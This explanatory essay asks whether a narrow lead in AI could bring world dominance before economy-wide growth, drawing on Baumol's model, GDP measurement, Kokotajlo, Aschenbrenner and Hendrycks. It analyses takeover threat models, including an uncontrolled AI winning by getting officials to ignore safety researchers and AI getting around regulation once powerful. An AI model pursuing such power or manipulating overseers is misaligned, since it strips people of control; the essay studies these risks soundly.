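# Could a narrow lead in AI bring dominance without economy-wide growth?

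## Decisive advantage, measured output and why the two can diverge

Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces, is the usual measure of a country's economic size and a common rough guide to its power, but some people who study advanced artificial intelligence doubt that it will remain a good guide to power. They worry about a narrow lead, meaning superiority in one or a few fields, such as AI research, cyber operations or a class of weapon, without a matching lead across the economy. Suppose a laboratory builds AI systems far better than anyone else's at research and at breaking into computers, and the statistical office later reports that the economy grew 2.4 per cent that year, about as much as the year before. Could the laboratory, or the government that controls it, have become dominant over everyone else during that year?

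The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a narrow lead in AI could bring dominance without economy-wide growth, so he rejects GDP as a measure of how close that danger is. Sceptics reply that lasting power requires factories, energy, soldiers and allies, and that acquiring them would show up in economic statistics. Both positions depend on what "dominance" means and on what GDP leaves out.

### What counts as a decisive advantage

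The standard term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes the definition: "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In Bostrom's book, "it" is a single AI project. Katja Grace's reading guide to the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), separates Bostrom's question of whether a project will attain such an advantage from his question of whether it will then use the advantage to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. The term therefore refers to a capacity, which someone could have without using.

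A decisive advantage requires much more than being ahead. *Superintelligence* ties it to the size of the gap between the leader and everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival equipped with today's systems but give no decisive edge over a rival whose systems are only slightly behind. Having the most capable technology also gives no advantage if everyone else is using it too. As Grace points out, the copies of one AI system could together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different parties control them, as usually happens with new technologies.

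Winning a war is not enough for dominance either, because a state can beat one opponent and remain exposed to others, or beat an army and fail to govern the population. The EA Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since it may require safety from both existing and future attacks. It also says that what counts as a decisive advantage depends on the era, since a technology that would have been enough for world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

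*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will make such an advantage possible, partly because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level. Bostrom's definition is more useful here because it doesn't specify a duration, so it allows for someone gaining control and then losing it.

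Forethought treats economic preponderance as a separate way to reach dominance. A country whose growth keeps accelerating could in theory come to produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output, and so dominate without attacking anybody. In the simplest version of the argument, where the rest of the world can trade among themselves, the country needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. The United States has about a quarter. GDP would be an excellent warning sign in this case, because the growth is itself the source of the power, but the harder case is a leader that never grows this way.

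An exchange in Grace's guide shows how estimates of the lead needed for dominance depend on what is measured. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader, diegocaleiro, objected that the team didn't need to outproduce the world and could pick a smaller target, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano replied that after a 1,000-fold gain the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that AI looked better suited to production than to war. Christiano was comparing total resources, while the reader was looking for the few that might be decisive, and GDP is a poor way to identify those.

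### What GDP leaves out

Statisticians compute GDP by adding consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports. In *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (Conversable Economist blog, 2026), Timothy Taylor describes the principle as recording transactions by quantity and market price. When the subject is growth, measured output means GDP adjusted for price changes.

Measured output does not separately count several things that bear on power. To avoid counting the same value twice, national accounts count only final goods separately, so flour sold to a bakery appears only as part of the price of bread. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) note in *Measuring the AI Economy* that AI output likewise enters the accounts largely as an intermediate good, one that firms use up in making something else, and is therefore not counted separately in the final figure.

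Measured output can also miss gains in what people make for their own use. In the discussion under Grace's guide, diegocaleiro imagined becoming 10,000 times better at building houses and then building just one, to live in. Market output would barely change. An AI laboratory that keeps its best system for its own research resembles that builder. National accounts count research as investment, but they generally value a firm's in-house research at cost. A breakthrough that took $10 million of computing and salaries adds about $10 million to measured output, whether it improves a spreadsheet or breaks a foreign army's encryption.

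Weapons raise the same difficulty because GDP counts them at the price the government pays. A squadron of aircraft that cannot fly adds as much to GDP as a missile that no defence can stop, if the two cost the same.

These gaps matter more because a technology with enormous effects often takes a shrinking share of spending, for a reason economists have known since the 1960s.

### The Baumol effect

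The economist William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) starts from the observation that some work is hard to make more productive. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, and audiences would not welcome attempts to use less. Manufacturing has no such limit, because the buyer of an air conditioner neither knows nor cares how many hours of labour went into it.

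Baumol's model has two sectors and one input, labour. Output per worker stays constant in the stagnant sector and grows at rate *r* in the progressive one. Wages are equal in both, since otherwise workers would leave the worse-paid sector. Musicians' pay therefore has to keep up with factory pay although musicians produce no more than before, and the cost of a concert rises without limit relative to the cost of an air conditioner. If buyers respond strongly to price, concerts dwindle. If instead people insist on consuming the two in fixed proportions, more and more of the labour force has to move into the stagnant sector. Total output then grows at the rate

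$$g = \frac{r}{1 + Ke^{rt}}$$

where *K* is the initial ratio of workers in the stagnant sector to workers in the progressive one and *t* is time in years. The rate falls towards zero. Take a labour force that starts evenly split, with productivity in the progressive sector rising 4 per cent a year. The economy begins by growing at 2 per cent. A century later it grows at about 0.07 per cent, although each factory worker now makes more than fifty times as much.

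This is the Baumol effect, in which sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of spending, so that slow sectors come to determine the growth of the whole economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They replace fixed proportions with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or good can replace another. When the elasticity is below 1, people buy more of a good when its relative price falls, but their spending on it still falls. Growth is then limited by whatever remains scarce, or in their words, "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year until hardly any are left for people, and labour still earns around two-thirds of GDP.

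Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit a richer model of this family to American data since 1950. Their central point is that in such economies even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in their simulation reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If it makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth eventually explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones and Tonetti call the numbers preliminary, and the exact figures from a fifty-year simulation deserve little trust. But the simulation does show that growth can remain unremarkable for decades while machines do most tasks.

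### A sector that becomes 10,000 times cheaper

A small invented economy makes the arithmetic visible. Nothing in it is an estimate for AI. One sector, which might produce software or drones, starts with a share *s* of 5 per cent of all spending. The elasticity of substitution *σ* between its product and everything else is 0.5. (For comparison, Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, a related but different quantity.) A discovery then cuts the sector's costs 10,000-fold, so that its price *p*, relative to the rest, falls from 1 to 0.0001. Workers can move freely between sectors. Total real output becomes

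$$Y = \left[s\,p^{1-\sigma} + (1-s)\right]^{-1/(1-\sigma)} = (0.05 \times 0.01 + 0.95)^{-2} \approx 1.107$$

times its old level, a rise of about 11 per cent. The sector's new share of spending is

$$s' = \frac{s\,p^{1-\sigma}}{s\,p^{1-\sigma} + (1-s)} = \frac{0.0005}{0.9505} \approx 0.05\%$$

Since labour is the only input, the sector's share of the workforce falls to the same 0.05 per cent, roughly a hundredth of what it was. Each remaining worker produces 10,000 times as much, so the sector's physical output rises about 105-fold. The workers who left raise output in the rest of the economy by about 5 per cent. Making the product free would hardly change the total rise in real output, which would stop at 10.8 per cent.

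The result depends heavily on the elasticity. With the same 5 per cent share and the same fall in cost:

| Elasticity | Total real output | Physical output of the sector | Its share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up 5% | up 5% | 0.0005% |
| 0.5 | up 11% | about 105 times | 0.05% |
| 1 | up 58% | 10,000 times | 5% |
| 2 | about 500 times | about 200,000 times | 99.8% |

Growth in the bottom row would be obvious to everyone. In the top row, growth is tiny, but the sector's output also barely increases, because buyers want its product only in fixed proportion to other things. The divergence that matters for power, a large increase in the sector's output with little growth in the whole economy, appears in between. The elasticity can also rise, because, as Coey (2025) observes, a large productivity gap gives firms a strong incentive to invent ways of substituting the cheap good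 for the expensive one.

Timing and the sector's initial size also matter. An 11 per cent rise in total output would be widely noticed if it happened in one year, but spread over ten years it adds about one percentage point to annual growth. If the sector starts with 1 per cent of spending instead of 5, its product still increases about a hundredfold, but total output rises by only 2 per cent, which could be hard to distinguish from an ordinary year's growth.

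The choice of index makes a large difference. Real GDP growth is an average of growth across sectors, weighted by each sector's share of spending. The 11 per cent figure applies if statisticians keep updating the weights as the price falls. Coey notes that valuing output at fixed prices would give a different answer. In this example, total output at the original prices would have risen more than sixfold. Both numbers are correct, but the updated weights reflect how little buyers value another unit of something they already have in abundance, and a general might value that unit quite differently.

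Suppose a government wants as much of the product as it can get and keeps the original 5 per cent of workers in the sector. Physical output rises the full 10,000-fold. Valued by ordinary buyers' preferences, total real output rises by only 5 per cent, less than before, because no workers have moved to the sectors where consumers wanted more. Keeping inputs fixed also explains the smaller figure for software reported by Balsinde (2026), who summarises a presentation of Jones and Tonetti's work: infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent.

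Even if AI can add only a few per cent to a country's GDP, it could still increase the country's production of a strategic good, such as cyber weapons, by a larger percentage.

But the same arithmetic applies to artificial light, which became vastly cheaper without letting anyone dominate the world. Coey, following the economist William Nordhaus, uses it as an example of huge gains that mostly never appeared in GDP. Whether abundance of a good confers power depends on what the good does to an opponent, and military power may have weak links of its own, since drones need targets, operators and bases. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) suggests one reason AI might help an attacker more than a producer. When an economy depends on every link in a chain, breaking one link can do great damage, so a system superhuman only at software could cause substantial harm by hacking the financial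 system long before it made anyone much richer. Domination, however, requires more than the ability to cause damage.

### AI in the American accounts in 2026

The United States is now a fair test of whether an economy can look ordinary during an AI boom. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy to estimate how GDP would have differed without data-centre construction. Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them runs at about 840 billion dollars a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. Yet the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the effect of the stock market boom that came with it.

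Imports explain most of the difference. Furman assumes that three-quarters of the additional equipment and construction comes from abroad, and imported chips add to investment but not to GDP, because imports are subtracted. The estimate leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, which Furman thinks are beginning, though he calls the signs "debatable and not large". The estimate comes from one model, as the article stresses, but Federal Reserve economists using a different approach also find small productivity effects so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and they report that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

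Measuring AI output directly gives a very different result. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI computing rose from 37 billion dollars in 2023 to 219 billion in 2025, more than 140 per cent a year, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year. Output grew faster than spending because better chips and algorithms cut the effective price of a given level of AI performance by about 94 per cent a year. The quality adjustment relies on benchmark scores, and they concede that they do not know how well these scores track economic value. They also had to assume that computing is split about equally between research and serving customers, because companies do not publish the figures.

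These figures only partly resemble the 10,000-fold example. In that example, the sector's share of spending collapses, whereas spending on AI has been rising much faster than the economy even as its price falls. This looks more like the lower rows of the table, or like investors paying in advance for uses that do not exist yet. The Baumol effect may come later. For now, much of the reason AI barely shows up in GDP is that the sector is still small, it imports its machines, and most firms have barely started using the product.

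Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter Import AI in 2026 that AI's capabilities seemed impossible to reconcile with an economy that stayed normal. A reader replied that GDP is a trailing indicator and was never meant to give warnings. The reader is right about GDP, but this supports Clark's practical point, since anyone who waits for output to change may learn of a decisive lead only after somebody has used it. However, output would also be expected to change little if AI gave nobody a decisive lead, so Furman's 0.3 per cent is consistent with both possibilities.

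### Cost, conversion and durability

Choosing between them means taking apart a claim that people usually argue about whole.

The question of cost is whether someone can gain a decisive capability by committing only a small share of an economy's resources. A small budget can understate the resources the capability depends on, because it can draw on a large industrial base that other people paid for. An AI laboratory employs few people, but it cannot train a model without chips, most of which are made abroad.

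Conversion means the steps that turn a capability into control over what other people or states do. It can fail if a government has a weapon it dares not use, or if it breaks into every network in a rival's capital and the rival still refuses to give way. A company must take more steps than a state because it starts with no army and is subject to a state's laws.

Durability is whether control lasts once it is won. Rivals copy and adapt, conquered populations resist, and secrets leak. A lead that brings control for eighteen months differs from one that lets its holder stop everyone else from catching up. A narrow lead may also be enough to win control, while keeping it takes a broad economy. In that case growth would matter, but only after control had been won, which is too late for it to serve as a warning.

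## The case that dominance can come before growth

Kokotajlo (2020), then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, made the argument most fully in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, published that December. Kokotajlo was answering colleagues who used world output to time AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, had defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever profitable. Christiano had defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Anyone who adopts these definitions will use growth figures to identify the dangerous period.

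Kokotajlo favored looking for the point of no return, after which most of the ability to reduce AI risk is gone. He had already suggested in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that this point might come years before the usual growth milestones. It could also come before anyone is dominant. For example, if officials accept a defective safety method and stop listening to its critics, the chance to prevent a disaster may pass. So only some of Kokotajlo's scenarios are relevant to whether a narrow lead can bring control over others.

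### One cause, two delays

In Kokotajlo's account, faster growth and a point of no return are both effects of advances in AI. (He could think of little else that might speed up the world economy within twenty years or so.) But each requires its own set of skills, and each takes its own time to appear once those skills exist. Let *a* be the year in which the skills arrive and *d* the delay that follows. Then

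$$t_{\text{power}} = a_{\text{power}} + d_{\text{power}}, \qquad t_{\text{growth}} = a_{\text{growth}} + d_{\text{growth}}$$

and power changes hands before growth accelerates whenever the sum on the left is smaller. This can happen even if the skills for growth come first. Suppose, with invented dates, that AI able to transform the economy exists in 2030 but takes eight years to spread, while AI able to win a political struggle exists only in 2034 and takes one year. Power changes hands in 2035 and growth accelerates in 2038.

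In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, robots and self-driving cars take years to reach enough users to affect world output. Meanwhile, somebody builds a more capable AI system, which only has to neutralise its opponents to gain dominance. By the time the robots and cars are in wide use, newer inventions have overtaken them, and growth jumps from 3 per cent a year to 300 per cent with no period of 30 per cent growth in between.

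Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two dates to coincide, because they would have to show that the skills are closely linked and that the delays are similar. This seems right, but it only shows that GDP is an unreliable guide to when the point of no return will come. If the dates are loosely connected, growth could just as well accelerate ten years before that point as ten years after it, and Kokotajlo accepts in the essay that growth might come first. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that the point of no return would probably come before growth accelerated. That stronger claim depends on his reasons for expecting a shorter route to power than to growth.

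It also depends on what counts as acceleration. Kokotajlo explained in the comments that he meant growth of about 9 per cent a year or more. By that definition, world economic growth of 6 per cent would not count, even though it is roughly double the usual rate.

### Why power might arrive sooner

Kokotajlo's simplest reason is that the skills needed for politics or war may be easier to develop than those needed to transform a whole economy. He offers no direct evidence, only the observation that AI researchers have often misjudged which skills would come first.

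A more specific argument is that new AI capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. To accelerate the whole economy, AI has to do a great many jobs for less than people charge, whereas a political faction might need only one very good adviser. Kokotajlo imagines a system that costs a million dollars a day to run. Many governments could easily afford the 365 million dollars a year, but the same money would pay 3,650 workers 100,000 dollars each, so the system would be absurdly expensive as a substitute for labour. In another of his scenarios, a government requisitions the country's large computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs 10,000 dollars per hour of thought. The AI is good enough to outmanoeuvre the government's opponents but far too expensive to replace an accountant.

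Such a gap would last perhaps two or three years if AI prices keep falling at their recent rate. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by about 94 per cent a year. At that rate, the 10,000-dollar hour would cost 600 dollars after one year and 36 dollars after two, which is within the range of ordinary wages. The million-dollar day would cost about 216 dollars after three years. The gap would last longer if prices at the frontier fell more slowly than they have for existing models. Someone would have to gain power before the gap closed, or at least before cheap copies had spread through the economy.

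AI takes time to spread through the economy because firms have to design products, test them, build factories and chip plants, and compete with established companies that have already paid their fixed costs. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, added that growth may even slow at first. He quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and the computer, which many sectors can use but only after costly restructuring. Kokotajlo later added a possibility raised by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that regulation might keep AI out of most of the economy until AI is powerful enough to get around the rules. Wars and political struggles can end sooner. Kokotajlo mentions that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

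By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier inventions. Companies could then deploy each generation widely in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. This disagreement is about *d*<sub>growth</sub>, and general principles won't settle it, because software can reach a billion users quickly but a chip plant takes longer to build.

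Leading states could deliberately lengthen the delay by hoarding AI. In something like a cold war, they might keep most of their best AI research off the market, so that the technology for faster growth existed but nobody could buy it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports a mild precedent. The American government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, days after its release, because of its hacking abilities. That is a much weaker measure than keeping a state's best systems secret for years. A company that hoarded would also lose sales that help pay for its next model, so long-term hoarding seems more plausible for a government than for a company.

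Kokotajlo also describes a research "sonic boom". AI tools might speed up research so much that several better generations of tools arrive before the first ones capable of raising growth have had time to do so. At least one of those later generations would be dangerous almost as soon as it existed.

Other routes on his list are weaker evidence for dominance. AI might damage public reasoning so badly that societies could no longer agree on safety measures, or it might help someone cause a global catastrophe. He remarks that dozens of actors can already cause such a catastrophe, while none can accelerate world growth, but this comparison concerns the power to destroy, rather than dominance. He also says that an AI might win merely by getting officials to keep ignoring a small group of safety researchers, which assumes that the AI's position would then improve with time. The AI would still have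 to defeat everyone else later, perhaps with the help of a much larger economy.

### Whether the skills arrive together

Kokotajlo argues that GDP is a poor guide whether the strategically important skills arrive together or separately, so the case does not depend on guesses about which skills come first. If they arrive together, AI goes from doing nothing important, through doing everything badly and expensively, to doing everything well and cheaply. Control of the world could then change hands almost at once, with growth following shortly afterwards, and GDP would be useless as a warning. If they arrive separately, the skills needed for power may come before or after those needed for growth.

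The argument omits the case in which the skills arrive together but slowly. Suppose AI spent fifteen years in the middle stage, doing everything a little worse than people and getting steadily cheaper. Businesses would find uses for it long before it could defeat an army, and growth would probably rise first. When the skills arrive together, GDP fails as a warning only if the middle stage is shorter than the time firms take to adopt the technology.

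### More ways to be useful than to seize power

An obvious objection is that there may be a few ways to seize power with AI, but there are thousands of ways to make money with it, so surely some growth would come first. Kokotajlo answers this briefly in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, a version of the essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website. To accelerate world growth, AI has to automate an unusually large fraction of the tasks that people do, say 30 per cent. By then, he thinks, it may well have automated enough tasks to make at least one point of no return possible.

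The figure of 30 per cent is a guess, but the formula for total output in the 10,000-fold example allows a rough check. Suppose the tasks that AI takes over make up 30 per cent of spending and become free, and the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks. Total output then rises by 43 per cent if the elasticity of substitution is 0, and roughly doubles if it is 0.5. Spread evenly over ten years on top of 3 per cent ordinary growth, these gains would produce growth of about 6.7 and 10.6 per cent a year, which are below and above Kokotajlo's threshold of 9 per cent.

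That makes 30 per cent a sensible order of magnitude if the automation takes about a decade. Kokotajlo gives no period, and the same change spread over a century would be unremarkable. The calculation also leaves out extra investment and faster research. The article *Eureka all day long* describes a model by the research group Epoch AI that includes such feedback. In that model, annual growth passes 20 per cent once AI can automate about a third of tasks, but the article also quotes one of the modellers calling the model "definitely wrong".

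The reply is right to distinguish a profitable use of AI from an acceleration in growth. One profitable application, or even fifty, will hardly move world output, because the Baumol effect limits what any small group of tasks can add. An acceleration requires many applications at once, while a seizure of power requires only one sufficient set of skills. The objector compares the number of ways to be useful with the number of ways to take over, but the useful applications must have a very large combined effect before they noticeably change world output.

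But seizing power also requires several skills at once. Someone might need AI that can plan over months, keep secrets, persuade officials, break into defended networks and respond when opponents change their tactics. If there were an independent 30 per cent chance that AI already had each of these five skills, the chance that it had all of them would be about 1 in 400. Even with twenty separate routes to power, each requiring five such skills, the chance that at least one was open would be only about 5 per cent.

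Treating the skills as independent is unfair to Kokotajlo, because a single general model usually supplies many skills together. It is more realistic to assume that AI masters tasks in order of difficulty. A route to power then opens when AI masters the hardest step on it, so the reply works only if the hardest step on the easiest route is among the easiest 30 per cent of all the tasks people do. That seems doubtful, since seizing power means outwitting capable people who are trying to prevent it.

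However, people can do the steps that AI cannot, which partly restores the force of the reply. For example, a general with an AI strategist still has soldiers to carry out the plans. A conspiracy might need only hundreds or thousands of people for the few jobs its AI cannot do, whereas the jobs AI cannot do in the economy occupy most of the workforce and hold back total output. A human faction with AI help could therefore succeed at a level of automation too low for an AI acting alone.

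If growth first rose to 5 or 6 per cent, Kokotajlo's claim would still hold under his own definition, but the whole world would have noticed. He also concedes that the market value of the leading AI companies is a significantly better guide than world output. His position is therefore compatible with plenty of economic warning signs in AI firms' share prices and sales. The reply refutes the inference that growth must come first because AI has so many uses, but it doesn't settle whether growth or dominance would come first.

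### States that keep control of their systems

In many of Kokotajlo's scenarios the winner is an AI system that nobody controls, whereas writers on national security usually have a state in mind. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) use statements by researchers, executives and strategists to reconstruct what they call the dominance doctrine. The doctrine has three steps. First, AI takes over AI research, and a small lead compounds until nobody can catch up. The leader then uses its systems to develop weapons and defences that give it a decisive strategic advantage. Finally, it easily neutralises its opponents, by threat or by force, and shuts down their AI programmes so that no rival can emerge.

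The doctrine assumes throughout that the operators keep control of their system. This is its main difference from what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine, whose adherents expect equally rapid progress but think humanity will lose control, according to their paper. Amadori and colleagues are describing other people's views, and few of those people state every step with confidence.

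Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes close to arguing that dominance can come before growth. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to supply billions of automated scientists who make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 in a 100-hour ground war. He suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

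The Gulf War shows that better sensors and guided weapons can help defeat a large army. But it isn't evidence that a narrow lead is enough, because the United States alone had an economy many times the size of Iraq's and had drawn on it for decades to develop those weapons. The victory also didn't give the coalition control of Iraq, where Saddam Hussein remained in power for another twelve years.

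In his narrowest and most tentative claim, Aschenbrenner writes that the first superintelligences would perhaps be enough for dominance "even before being broadly deployed", because they could shut down enemy forces by hacking or threaten every opposing leader with small drone swarms. He also thinks the advantage would likely extend to an enemy's nuclear deterrent. The side in the lead might not have to attack, since a rival that knew it had lost could agree to stop competing in exchange for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

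In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner explains why all this might happen while the economy still looks ordinary. He accepts the economists' argument that the tasks AI cannot do will hold back growth, but replies that AI research is a small part of the economy and that AI could automate it completely while human barbers still cut hair. Later, laws might keep human doctors and lawyers in work and slow GDP growth, while competition between states might remove the barriers to military production.

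Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in rapid progress because he launched an investment fund alongside his essays (The New Atlantis, *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*). In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Whether capability leads to control depends heavily on how governments behave, and his forecasts of that kind have held up less well.

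Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made a more guarded version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two levels of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave its rivals subject to its will.

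They think fully automated AI research could lead to either. In their illustration, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the whole effort sped up progress only tenfold, it would fit ten years of AI development into one.

Yet Hendrycks and colleagues advise against trying to gain dominance this way. They argue that rivals would see the data centres by satellite and sabotage or attack them before the project succeeded, and that a state that rushed ahead would probably lose control of its own systems. They also doubt that a good design is enough. A superintelligence might work out how to build a complete missile defence, but how fast a country built it could still depend on the factories it already had. They note that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany used it more systematically in the Second.

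### Growth later, or no growth at all

None of these authors argues that a state could dominate the world without its economy ever taking off. Aschenbrenner expects growth of 30 per cent a year or more, and thinks the leader's GDP would far exceed that of its rivals within a decade. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "explosive economic growth" and expect a nation's economic power to depend on its stock of AI chips. According to Amadori and colleagues, the capabilities that adherents of the dominance doctrine expect include an explosion in industrial production. Kokotajlo's claim is about the order of events, and his scenarios also end in very fast growth.

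They all involve a window between a breakthrough in AI research and its effects on the wider economy. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) likewise expect an industrial explosion to begin after an explosion in AI capability and to proceed more slowly. If a leader can gain control within that window, people watching GDP will get no warning. But if it needs robot factories first, as it would for Aschenbrenner's billions of drones, growth is part of how it wins, and the case is one of economic preponderance.

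The window could also be much longer than these authors expect. RAND, the American policy research organisation, modelled a world in which fully autonomous AI can replace human workers, and found annual GDP growth only 3.8 percentage points higher on average than in a world where AI assists them. Growth at that rate would leave more time for a narrow lead to matter, but the leader would lack the production on which much of Aschenbrenner's military case relies.

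### The premises

The case for any single route to dominance before growth rests on seven premises. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all seven were true would be about 21 per cent. Kokotajlo lists many routes partly for this reason, since one may still work if another fails. However, routes that share a premise all fail if that premise is false.

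1. Some set of AI skills, well short of the ability to do most jobs, is enough to gain control over rivals.
2. Those skills arrive and take effect before AI has noticeably raised growth. Christiano expects the opposite order.
3. One state, company or AI system has the skills while its rivals do not, for long enough to use them.
4. Existing chips, power stations and factories can supply whatever else the leader needs. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt this for missile defence.
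5. The system obeys its operators, unless the system itself is the one taking power.
6. Rivals cannot sabotage the project in time, retaliate at a price the leader is unwilling to pay, or simply refuse to give way.
7. Control lasts until the leader can keep its rivals from catching up, either by shutting down their AI programmes or by building the large economy that it did not need at the start.

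## The case that lasting power needs a broad economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks countries gain more from using a new technology widely than from having it first. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he asks why some countries won economic leadership during the industrial revolutions while others, often the inventors' home countries, did not. He attributes the difference to diffusion, meaning how quickly firms in every sector of a country's economy adopt a general-purpose technology such as electricity. If he is right, a state that keeps its best AI inside a laboratory gives up most of what AI could add to its power.

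### Inventors and users

Ding argues against the older view that a country rises by monopolising a "leading sector", a new and fast-growing industry such as textiles or chemicals. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews the book and summarises its cases. In the First Industrial Revolution, Britain had enough mechanics and engineers to spread machinery across many trades. In the late nineteenth century, German chemists made the famous discoveries, but the United States overtook Britain because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through so much of its industry. In the 1980s, Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics, but computers spread further and faster through the American economy, and the United States had the productivity boom of the 1990s.

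Japan is the most useful of these cases because the older view says it should have overtaken the United States. Ding attributes its failure to do so mainly to education. He argues that many ordinary engineers who can fit a technology to a particular business matter more to a country than a few star scientists. David Kang, one of the reviewers, doubts that this was the main reason. He points out that Japan had a much smaller population, and that after 1990 it put off economic reform and grew by less than 1 per cent a year. Ding replies that national power depends on both economic size and efficiency, and that Japan came close on both, with total output at 71 per cent of the American level and output per person at about 85 per cent.

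That yardstick gives odd results. Multiplying output by output per person puts Japan at its peak at about 60 per cent of the United States. China today, with 65 per cent of American output and four times the people, scores about 11 per cent. Few generals would consider Japan in the early 1990s more formidable than China today. The index may be a fair measure of what an economy could support, but it leaves out what a state has chosen to build.

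Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, complains that the theory leaves out politics and can identify a general-purpose technology only in retrospect. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that some countries that were very good at spreading technology never dominated anyone. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding himself said that his book is about how new technology gave Britain economic leadership, if technology was what did it, and not about why Britain became a great power in general. Showing that economic leadership led to power over other states would require evidence about armed forces.

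### What electricity did for armies

Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue in *Engines of power* that a general-purpose technology strengthens an army differently from a new weapon. The technology improves dozens of military activities and raises the output of the factories that supply the army, but both effects come late because officers, engineers and suppliers first have to reorganise their work.

Their main case is electricity. Armies and navies got searchlights, telephones, wireless and electrically fired guns from it. On the new dreadnought battleships, electric range finders and communications let crews control the heavy guns centrally and hit targets at long range. Writers of the time had expected electric weapons instead. An 1889 publication described engines that would deliver shocks on the battlefield, and another in 1896 predicted rays of destruction.

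Progress was slow even where the equipment existed. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Armed forces also had to compete with industry for skilled people. In the years before 1914, civilian electricians in the United States could make about $100 a month, two and a half times what the army paid a sergeant with similar skills. The army had preferred direct current for its coastal forts but eventually switched to alternating current because civilian utilities used it.

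Russia had no such industry. Its forces jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904, one of the first uses of electronic warfare, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical company and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans learned its marching orders from its radio messages and took 100,000 prisoners.

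To test whether Russia was simply bad at new technology, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which appeared at about the same time and had few civilian uses. Russia did much better with these. It entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines and had launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. Its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant ships in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines in the Baltic sank fifteen in total.

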